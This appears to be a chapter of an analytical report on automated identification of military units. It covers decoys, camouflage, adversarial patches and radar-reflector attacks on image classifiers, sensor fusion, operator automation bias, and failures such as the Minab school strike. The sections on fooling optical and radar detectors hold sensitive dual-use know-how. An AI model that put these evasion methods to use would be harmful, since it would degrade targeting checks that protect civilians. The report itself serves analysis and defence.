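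Russia buys inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems from Chinese manufacturers such as Gauss. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which retells a Daily Telegraph investigation. The makers advertise models that imitate heat and radio signals. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that they also sell shelters that give off heat to suggest there is equipment inside. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these products.

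The size of the trade is uncertain too. taz reports imports of about 110 million euros and treats them as inflatable weapons. TechRadar gives at least $121.8 million for a customs category that includes inflatable decoys, but notes that the category also covers camping and sports goods, so the total doesn't show what Russia spends on decoys. For an earlier year, 2021, Russian media reported purchases of inflatable military replicas worth almost $600,000.

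Some decoys are meant to make the enemy transmit. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* reports that a Ukrainian commander said his side had sent hundreds of decoy drones, and that newer ones look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. Russian crews who switch on their radars to track the decoys reveal the radars' positions. Dagens got the commander's remarks through two other outlets, so the details are uncertain.

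These reports describe dummy vehicles, launchers and aircraft, not a dummy battalion with its own supply traffic. But a limited number of decoys can cause a real unit to be misidentified. Suppose a mechanised infantry battalion has 10 tanks and 30 fighting vehicles, and a program compares it with the two earlier templates, an armoured unit with 75% tanks and a mechanised unit with 25%. If the battalion adds 30 inflatable tanks, the detector reports 40 tanks and 30 fighting vehicles. A program that treats every label as correct would then favour the armoured unit by 3^10, or 59,049 to 1.

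### Tyres and stripes

Armies can also disguise real equipment to make its type harder to recognise. A satellite image from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian air base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

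Moore's explanation is credible, but the reports of her remarks give no success rate. Business Insider quotes her as calling a plane with tyres on its wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that is hard for many computer-vision models to identify. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* had earlier called the effectiveness of the tyres unknown and suggested that they might also break up the aircraft's infrared signature. A person looking at a sharp photograph would still recognise the bomber.

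In 2026, Russian military vehicles appeared with vivid stripes. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes the vehicles unlike the images used to train the classifier. He expected any one pattern to have "a brief shelf life", because engineers can retrain the classifier. But they would need thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the enemy can repaint in the meantime.

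### Patterns made to mislead optical detectors

Tyres and stripes may confuse a network simply because they are unfamiliar. Researchers have also used computers to design "adversarial patterns" to fool a particular network. In most of these tests the attacker has a complete copy of the network. A real enemy would rarely have one, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the patterns' effect than to a forecast of it.

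The effect is large when researchers paste the pattern into an existing picture. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a detector that looks for cars from above:

| Pasted into the picture | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.2% |
| Random colours on the roof | 20.0% |
| Optimised pattern on the roof | 6.0% |
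| Random colours around the car | 27.3% |
| Optimised pattern around the car | 7.5% |

By this measure, random colours on the roof account for 36 of the 50 points lost, so much of the effect requires no knowledge of the network. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. Those patterns were clearly better than random colours at lowering the detector's confidence.

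*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested printed patterns on real cars, filmed from heights of about 40 m and 60 m. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal value, depending on the car, the light and the place. If the normal score is 90%, it would fall to between 18%, where most systems would drop the detection, and 68%, where many would still report the car.

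In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested outdoors whether printed patterns could fool object detectors. They fixed patterns to a Jeep in the Californian desert, laid others on the ground, and filmed them from a drone, mostly from about 120 m up. They found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended, although one did work when they pasted it into a picture of the same desert.

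Scale is the most likely reason for the difference. In a digital test, Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking the pattern or the picture to 89.5% of its original size was enough to cancel the effect. The researchers in the 2021 study had optimised their patterns on pictures of the two places where they later tested them. An army seldom knows where an enemy drone will fly or how high, so the desert test is probably closer to wartime conditions. The desert test is not conclusive, because the researchers who ran it had limited computing power and judged some of the results by eye.

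On a battlefield, some patterns would draw attention to the vehicle they were supposed to hide. In one of Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests, a pattern cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle and also reported many that were not there.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that most earlier camouflage patterns for whole vehicles lose much of their effect when the camera views the vehicle's side from a low angle. It presents a new pattern that it reports is effective from all sides.

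In a driving simulator, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) measured a detector's average precision at 90.2% for a plain vehicle and 86.8% for one with an older camouflage pattern, averaged over camera angles from 0 to 60 degrees above the horizontal. At 60 degrees, the detector scored 45.3% on both, so the steep view lowered detection far more than the pattern did. In the distance tests, the simulated camera was 5 to 15 m away, much closer than a reconnaissance drone would normally fly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports strong effects from patches at several angles and distances, but those tests used model aircraft.

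### Patterns made to mislead radar

An attacker can change a vehicle's radar image with metal reflectors, which add bright dots. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a radar image from a real flight, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*. They simulated it on the MSTAR images. The fooling rate is the share of correctly identified images that the network gets wrong once the reflectors are there:

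| What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Simulated reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact angle | One | 99.2% |
| The angle to within 45 degrees | One | 47.3% |
| Nothing | Four, optimised | 69.1% |
| Nothing | Four, mostly random | 7.4% |

The 7.4% figure shows that bright dots alone do little harm. The 99.2% figure is easy to overrate, because the researchers tested each arrangement only on the image they had optimised it for. The attacker again had a copy of the network, and the simulation ignored shadows and echoes between the reflectors and the vehicle. The arrangement also stops being optimal if the vehicle moves against its background.

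Attacks tend to succeed less often against networks the attacker doesn't know. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) reports an average success rate of 26.25% against three such networks, and 35.25% with an improved method. But an arrangement that Lemeire and colleagues optimised on one network fooled a different one 76.9% of the time.

Jamming, or sending signals to disturb a radar, could in principle have a similar effect. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) edited 100 radar images of ships to imitate jamming. The detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. It missed 41% of the ships instead of 4%, and its false alarms rose from about 4 to 102 per 100 images. The attack used a copy of the detector and the known positions of the ships,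 and the jammer is still a proposal.

One experiment did use real hardware. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), a second transmitter added a false target to the data of a short-range imaging radar. The researchers often needed many attempts to synchronise the signals, even though they controlled both devices. Doing the same to a radar on a moving aircraft or a satellite would be much harder.

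### Countering the patterns

Looking again from another direction is a simple defence. In the radar simulations, an attacker who knew the exact angle succeeded almost every time, while one who had to prepare for every angle succeeded 69% of the time. If two looks from different angles were independent, the second attacker would fool both 48% of the time. The looks are not fully independent, because the reflectors are the same. Even if both looks produced wrong labels, the labels might differ, which would give an operator who saw both a reason to doubt them.

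Woo and Lee suggest looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and checking whether the detector's responses change oddly from one video frame to the next, but they did not test either defence. They cite a benchmark in which Zheng and colleagues showed that how accurately a program locates a patch does not reliably predict how well the defence works. A test therefore has to measure whether the detector finds the vehicle once the defence has been applied.

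Hartnett and colleagues' scale test suggests another defence, running the detector on each image at several sizes. An attacker could prepare for this by optimising the pattern over a range of sizes, although when Hartnett and colleagues tried this, it did not improve the results. For radar, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that its simulated attack also helps engineers defend a network against such reflectors. No field measurements of any of these defences appear to be public.

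### Do several sensors together defeat decoys?

When an army has several kinds of sensor, a decoy has to match the real equipment on all of them, because a single mismatch can reveal it. A plain inflatable tank, for example, is cold, sends no radio signals and leaves no ruts, so a heat camera, a radio receiver or a photograph of the ground should expose it.

Several checks together can distinguish real battalions from decoys more reliably than one check can, if the checks are independent. Suppose that real battalions pass each of three checks (heat, radio and tracks) 80% of the time, and decoys pass each one 20% of the time. A real battalion is then 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, times as likely as a decoy to pass all three. If the odds were 2 to 1 in favor of a real battalion before the checks, they become 128 to 1 when the group passes all three, a probability of about 99%.

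Decoys that can fool several sensors make the identification less reliable. If decoys with heaters and transmitters pass the heat and radio checks 60% of the time, each of those ratios drops from 4 to 1.33. The combined ratio is then about 7 and the probability 93%, mainly because of the track check. If the decoys also pass the track check 60% of the time, the probability is 83%, not much higher than the 67% before the checks.

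Checks of a target's heat and radio signals may not be independent. A maker who gives a decoy a convincing heater probably also gives it a convincing transmitter, so a decoy that passes one check is more likely to pass the other. Nausner and Hubner's method assumes independent errors, but a deceiver tries to fool both checks at once.

Numbers are a bigger problem, because decoys are cheap. Robert Tollast of RUSI points out that replicas are far easier to make than the equipment they imitate, which allows production in large quantities, as El Español reports. Suppose that a combined check exposes 90% of decoys and wrongly rejects 10% of real tanks:

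| In the area | Real tanks that pass | Decoys that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks, 100 decoys | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 tanks, 300 decoys | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 100 tanks, 1,000 decoys | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The check is equally good in each row, but if a drone takes 15 minutes per object, checking everything in the last row would take 275 hours of flying. Ten drones would need more than a day, and many of the real tanks would have moved by then. El Español describes this burden as part of the decoys' purpose, because Ukraine has to use intelligence resources to verify each target.

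Deception also takes resources. Heaters need power, transmitters need operators, and a dummy supply column needs drivers and fuel. The more complete the imitation of a battalion, the closer it comes to needing the resources of a real one. This may be why the reports from Ukraine are about dummy equipment and not dummy battalions.

Mixing decoys with real vehicles is cheaper than faking a whole unit, and harder to expose. In the example of the mechanised battalion with 30 inflatable tanks among its 40, the fuel trucks, the radio net and most of the ruts are real. They are good evidence of a battalion, but very weak evidence that all 40 tanks are genuine. Using several sensors therefore helps most when the analyst checks vehicles individually, which also takes the most time.

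### When one planner controls several sources

Agreement between sources can itself be part of a deception. In 1944, the Allies persuaded Germany that the invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, not in Normandy. The operation, Fortitude, used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and double agents, according to El Español. German intelligence could mistake an agent's report and an intercepted message for independent evidence of the same army, when both came from the same deception plan.

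Suppose an analyst has two reports that an enemy army exists, gives each a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplies them to get 16. If the enemy controls both sources, the reports would agree whether or not the army existed, so the combined ratio is close to 1. More reports from channels the enemy controls would not help. The analyst would need a source outside the enemy's control, such as a photograph of the camps that the enemy had not expected anyone to take.

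False radio traffic is a particular problem for software that identifies emitters, because the radios can be genuine. The software may identify their type correctly and still infer a unit that does not exist. Radio-frequency fingerprinting might reveal that three radios are simulating thirty, if the receiver has a strong enough signal. Bearings could show that stations supposedly spread over 20 km are all transmitting from one wood.

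### Altered images and records

An enemy who breaks into a computer can alter images directly, without building anything. Hartnett and colleagues consider such digital attacks less realistic than they seem, because an intruder in a military network could do more destructive things than add a pattern to a picture. They make an exception for images that one service collects and another processes, since someone could alter them in transit. In that case, the attacks' high success rates in digital tests matter more than their failures in the desert.

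Comparing the file with the supplier's original would reveal a change made on the way, but not one made before the supplier stored it. A picture of the same place from a second supplier would help reveal either kind of change. There seems to be no public case with measured results for a system that identifies units.

A false entry in the order of battle could do as much damage as a false image. In the first example of Bayes' rule, the evidence raised prior odds of 1 to 4 that the unit was an armoured battalion to a probability of 60%. If an intruder changes the records so that the program starts with odds of 4 to 1, the same evidence gives 96%, even though every sensor worked correctly. An analyst could find the change by running the match again without the suspect entry.

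## What operators do with machine identifications

An operator can over-rely on a suggestion such as "likely an armoured battalion" by accepting it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

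Automation bias leads operators to act on a machine's wrong suggestions (errors of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission).

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how analysts respond when software identifies an enemy unit, or one with serving imagery analysts as participants. In the closest experiments, people identify a single aircraft or soldier.

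### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The experiment went like this:

1. Practise. Participants learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and identified five aircraft with no time limit. They found out after each one whether they were right.
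2. Identify. They then saw ten more aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden.
3. Get advice. After each answer, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" usually gave its own identification. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.
4. Decide. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, even when it came from an adviser described as extensively tested.

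Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they did so for AI advice depended on their background in AI, according to the researchers' statistical model:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
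| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it. The table alone doesn't prove this, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right. The results at the top of the knowledge scale are also uncertain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

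Another result supports their conclusion better. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly in practice, and at the cases where following the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among those with little background in AI, about 50% of these changes were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

Participants who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points, and people with little general trust in AI mostly ignored the description.

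The experiment's main weakness is that most participants could hardly do the task. On average, they identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Trained analysts have more reason to rely on their own judgement, so these rates may not apply to them.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison uses only AI advice on the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves:

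| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of over-reliance because it leaves out trials in which the advice was right. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

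Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. The number of trials makes this doubtful. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 520 advised trials. The percentages are shares of 516 trials, so they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment is therefore useful evidence on over-reliance but poor evidence on under-reliance.

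It also can't show whether West Point's training made the difference. Cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but nobody assigned that training at random. They also chose to take part, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped but leave the cause open.

The cadets were influenced more than the public by how well tested they were told the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested and in 4.6% when the instructions said it was still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. A table in the same paper puts the overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more reliable than the figures themselves. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but it didn't help them, because the adviser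 described as extensively tested was no more accurate.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public did so in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. Some apparent automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

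### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested how knowing an aid's reliability affects the people using it. The aid sends a radio query to the target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If there is no answer, the aid shows "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder.

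In a simulation, 24 participants identified targets with and without an identification aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants were better at adjusting how readily they treated a target as hostile. Participants who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance. Telling people how reliable an aid is therefore seems to help, although they may not act on that information consistently. The study was small, and its task was much simpler than identifying a unit.

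The explanation that comes with a suggestion can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that this can happen when an explanation is too simple or takes too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also found that the best designs encourage users to check the machine's output for themselves.

Better software doesn't remove the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An accurate aid still makes fewer mistakes, but its users are less likely to notice them.

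### Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a normal commercial route. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one linked it to a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft.

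The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The display also made the aircraft's altitude harder to check, because it showed the figure on a small readout and not on the large screens.

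Kahn and colleagues present the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US military inquiry's account fits a misreading better, because the correct altitude was available but crew members reported a different one.

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, and the battery's crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that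 the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. During the campaign, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so an object in the sky was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than an enemy missile. Horowitz and Kahn call the accidents a cascade of human and machine failures, in which standard practice favoured the automatic settings.

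More trust in the data might have saved the airliner, while less trust in the software might have saved the Tornado, so general advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, could have prevented only one of these accidents.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives a toll of 168 students and 14 teachers.

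Before the strike, an outdated record listed the school site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the site went through the targeting process under that label. No account describes software inferring a naval unit from vehicles counted at the school, so the strike was not a failure of unit identification. But it shows what can happen when a targeting staff receives a wrong identification and does not check it.

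The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

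There had been warnings about old data, but they concerned the databases in general. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The only warning about the school itself in any of the accounts is the analyst's note.

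The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there, so its age would not fully explain the mistake. Either the pictures did not show these details, or nobody checked whether they showed a school.

### How the target got through

The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said the order for such an attack left less time to finalise the targets. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, the Maven Smart System reduced much of that work to several minutes.

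Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the school. The strikes hit a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show the time spent on each target, because staff had prepared many of them beforehand and could work on several at once.

Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said. It isn't clear why. They may have made an error of omission, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current. If the software was not checking the record's age, the absence of a warning was not evidence of that. The experiments with the public and the cadets could not detect this kind of error because they tested only how people respond to advice they receive.

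Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

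Palantir is right that the record was wrong before Maven received it. But an operator can't tell from a contract what the software has checked. If the display doesn't show when someone last confirmed a target's identity, an operator may assume that the software has checked it.

Other checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it isn't clear whether Central Command used it.

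The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, which map civilian surroundings and suggest safer ways to strike, did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The military had also decided not to involve the teams in planning. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

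Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. The numbers of missed errors and false alarms are also unknown.

### What has been published

Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, many of them involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Several of the news reports also rely on the same Bloomberg reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

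The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike was still unpublished after the November 2026 midterm elections, The Atlantic wrote on 22 November, as relayed by Lebanon 24. Officials had said that it was all but complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that they intended to hold it until after the elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release.

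In July, CNN reported that the military had already delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

People briefed on the investigation told the New York Times that, according to preliminary findings, Central Command had built the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. ARY News presented these findings in March as the Pentagon accepting responsibility. The US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility months later, according to the Los Angeles Times.

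A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and called this failure worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not legally binding.

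The satellite images are also public, so anyone can check that the site had changed. But the claims about AI, including the claim that staff relied too much on Maven, still depend on the unnamed officials. The Pentagon's report could confirm that claim, correct it or leave it out.

### Does human review work at speed?

Supporters of systems like Maven argue that machines catch what tired people miss. Some evidence supports this. In Somalia, Maven detected a person in the bushes, though it also raised many false alarms there. Software could also have easily compared the Minab target with public maps. Some targeting experts want an automatic check like this that would refer anything unusual to a person.

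The shortage of people trained in targeting strengthens the case for such checks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. But he said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports.

Critics doubt that a person who approves targets very quickly is really reviewing them. They point to an officer who, speaking to Bloomberg in 2024, described working with Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. At the top rate, he would have 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

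The quotation is evidence that the officer worked quickly, but not that he made mistakes. If all 80 suggestions were correct, he was right to accept them, and colleagues may already have checked them. It would be more worrying if he also accepted any wrong ones, but neither he nor the military has published figures on that.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of a poorer view. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests a different problem, which is that it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. If a system is right 99% of the time, an officer who checks 80 targets an hour will see a wrong identification only about every 75 minutes.

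The best-known dispute about the speed of review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that searches large databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports claimed officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues write that this was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the main risk came from the commanders' rules, because even an officer who reviewed each case carefully would have approved weak identifications if the rules allowed them.

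Minab is stronger evidence for the critics because analysts had reviewed the building several times over the years and nobody corrected the record. No one is known to have approved the school as a target in seconds. A second reviewer who sees only the same outdated record is likely to make the same mistake, even with plenty of time. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed other information, such as a recent image, a public map or the analyst's note from 2019.

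An armed force could measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a targeting staff could similarly add targets with known errors to the queue during exercises. The measurement matters because the military could truthfully say that a person approved every target even if reviewers missed most of the errors. If 30 of 1,000 suggested targets are wrong, reviewers who stop 90% of the errors let 3 through, while reviewers who stop 10% let 27 through.

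The test would also have to count the correct targets that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every error. Varying the time allowed for each target would show how much accuracy reviewers lose by working faster. No armed force appears to have published such a test for Maven or any similar system.

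## How to weigh a stated confidence

An operator who reads "armoured battalion, 85%" has to find out what the 85% measures before deciding how far to rely on it. The number can come from four places:

| Where the 85% comes from | What it measures | Is it the probability of an armoured battalion? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | How strongly the network prefers one label for one vehicle | No. At best it is the probability that this vehicle is a tank |
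| A template's fitness | How well the group matches one stored description | No. A rival template may score 80% |
| A calculation over listed units | The share of belief left for this type after the evidence | Yes, if the list is complete and the inputs are right |
| A language model | What the model wrote when someone asked for a percentage | Only if somebody has compared such percentages with outcomes |

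If a display showed the fitness of 0.625 from Schubert's example as "63%", operators could mistake the figure for a probability.

The third kind of number is the most useful, but it covers only the units on the list. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the group is something else, such as decoys or an improvised force. The 85% then applies to the remaining 80%, and the probability of an armoured battalion is 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%.

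### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 identifications it makes at 85% confidence are right. To check this, an engineer groups past identifications by stated confidence and calculates the share that was right in each group. A reliability diagram plots that share against the stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

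The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over the bins of (share of all cases in the bin × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Here is an invented record of 100 identifications:

| Average confidence | Identifications | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

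The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.12, so the stated confidence is off by 12 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show whether the stated confidence is too high or too low. If 27 of the 30 identifications in the middle row had been correct, the stated confidence there would have been too low, but the ECE would still be 0.12.

A low ECE does not make a system useful either. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that a program can be calibrated by giving the base rate for every input. If one battalion in five is armoured, a program that answers "20% armoured" every time has an ECE of zero, but an operator learns nothing about any particular battalion.

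Checking calibration also takes many cases. An army would need about 200 identifications stated at 85% confidence to measure their accuracy to within 5 percentage points either way, and somebody would have to establish the true unit each time. The Army's 1992 test on real forces had only 74 battalions in total.

### Recalibration

Engineers can often correct a network's confidence without retraining it. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all of the network's scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax formula turns them into shares. The earlier scores of 4 for a tank, 2 for a fighting vehicle and 1 for a truck gave shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the shares become 63%, 23% and 14%. The label is still "tank", so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the temperature using held-out data, labelled images that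 the network did not train on.

*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compared three such corrections on the MSTAR radar images of vehicles. Temperature scaling worked best, whether the network had trained on all the training images or only a tenth of them. The other two helped little or made calibration worse. When the network had trained on a tenth of the images, one of these two had an ECE of 0.30 at one setting and 0.06 at another. A supplier who tried several settings and reported the best could therefore make a system look well calibrated.

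The same test shows why one measure isn't enough. Lee and Kim also report the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a program gives the true type a lower probability. It fell only from 2.98 to 2.79. If the test used the usual ten vehicle types, a program that gave each type a 10% probability every time would have scored better, at 2.30.

### When conditions change

A temperature is right for the kind of images the engineer used to choose it. If identifications at 85% confidence were right 85% of the time in the desert but only 40% of the time in snow, the display might still show 85% in snow because the stored temperature had not changed. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most research on calibration methods long avoided this problem by taking the calibration and test images from the same source.

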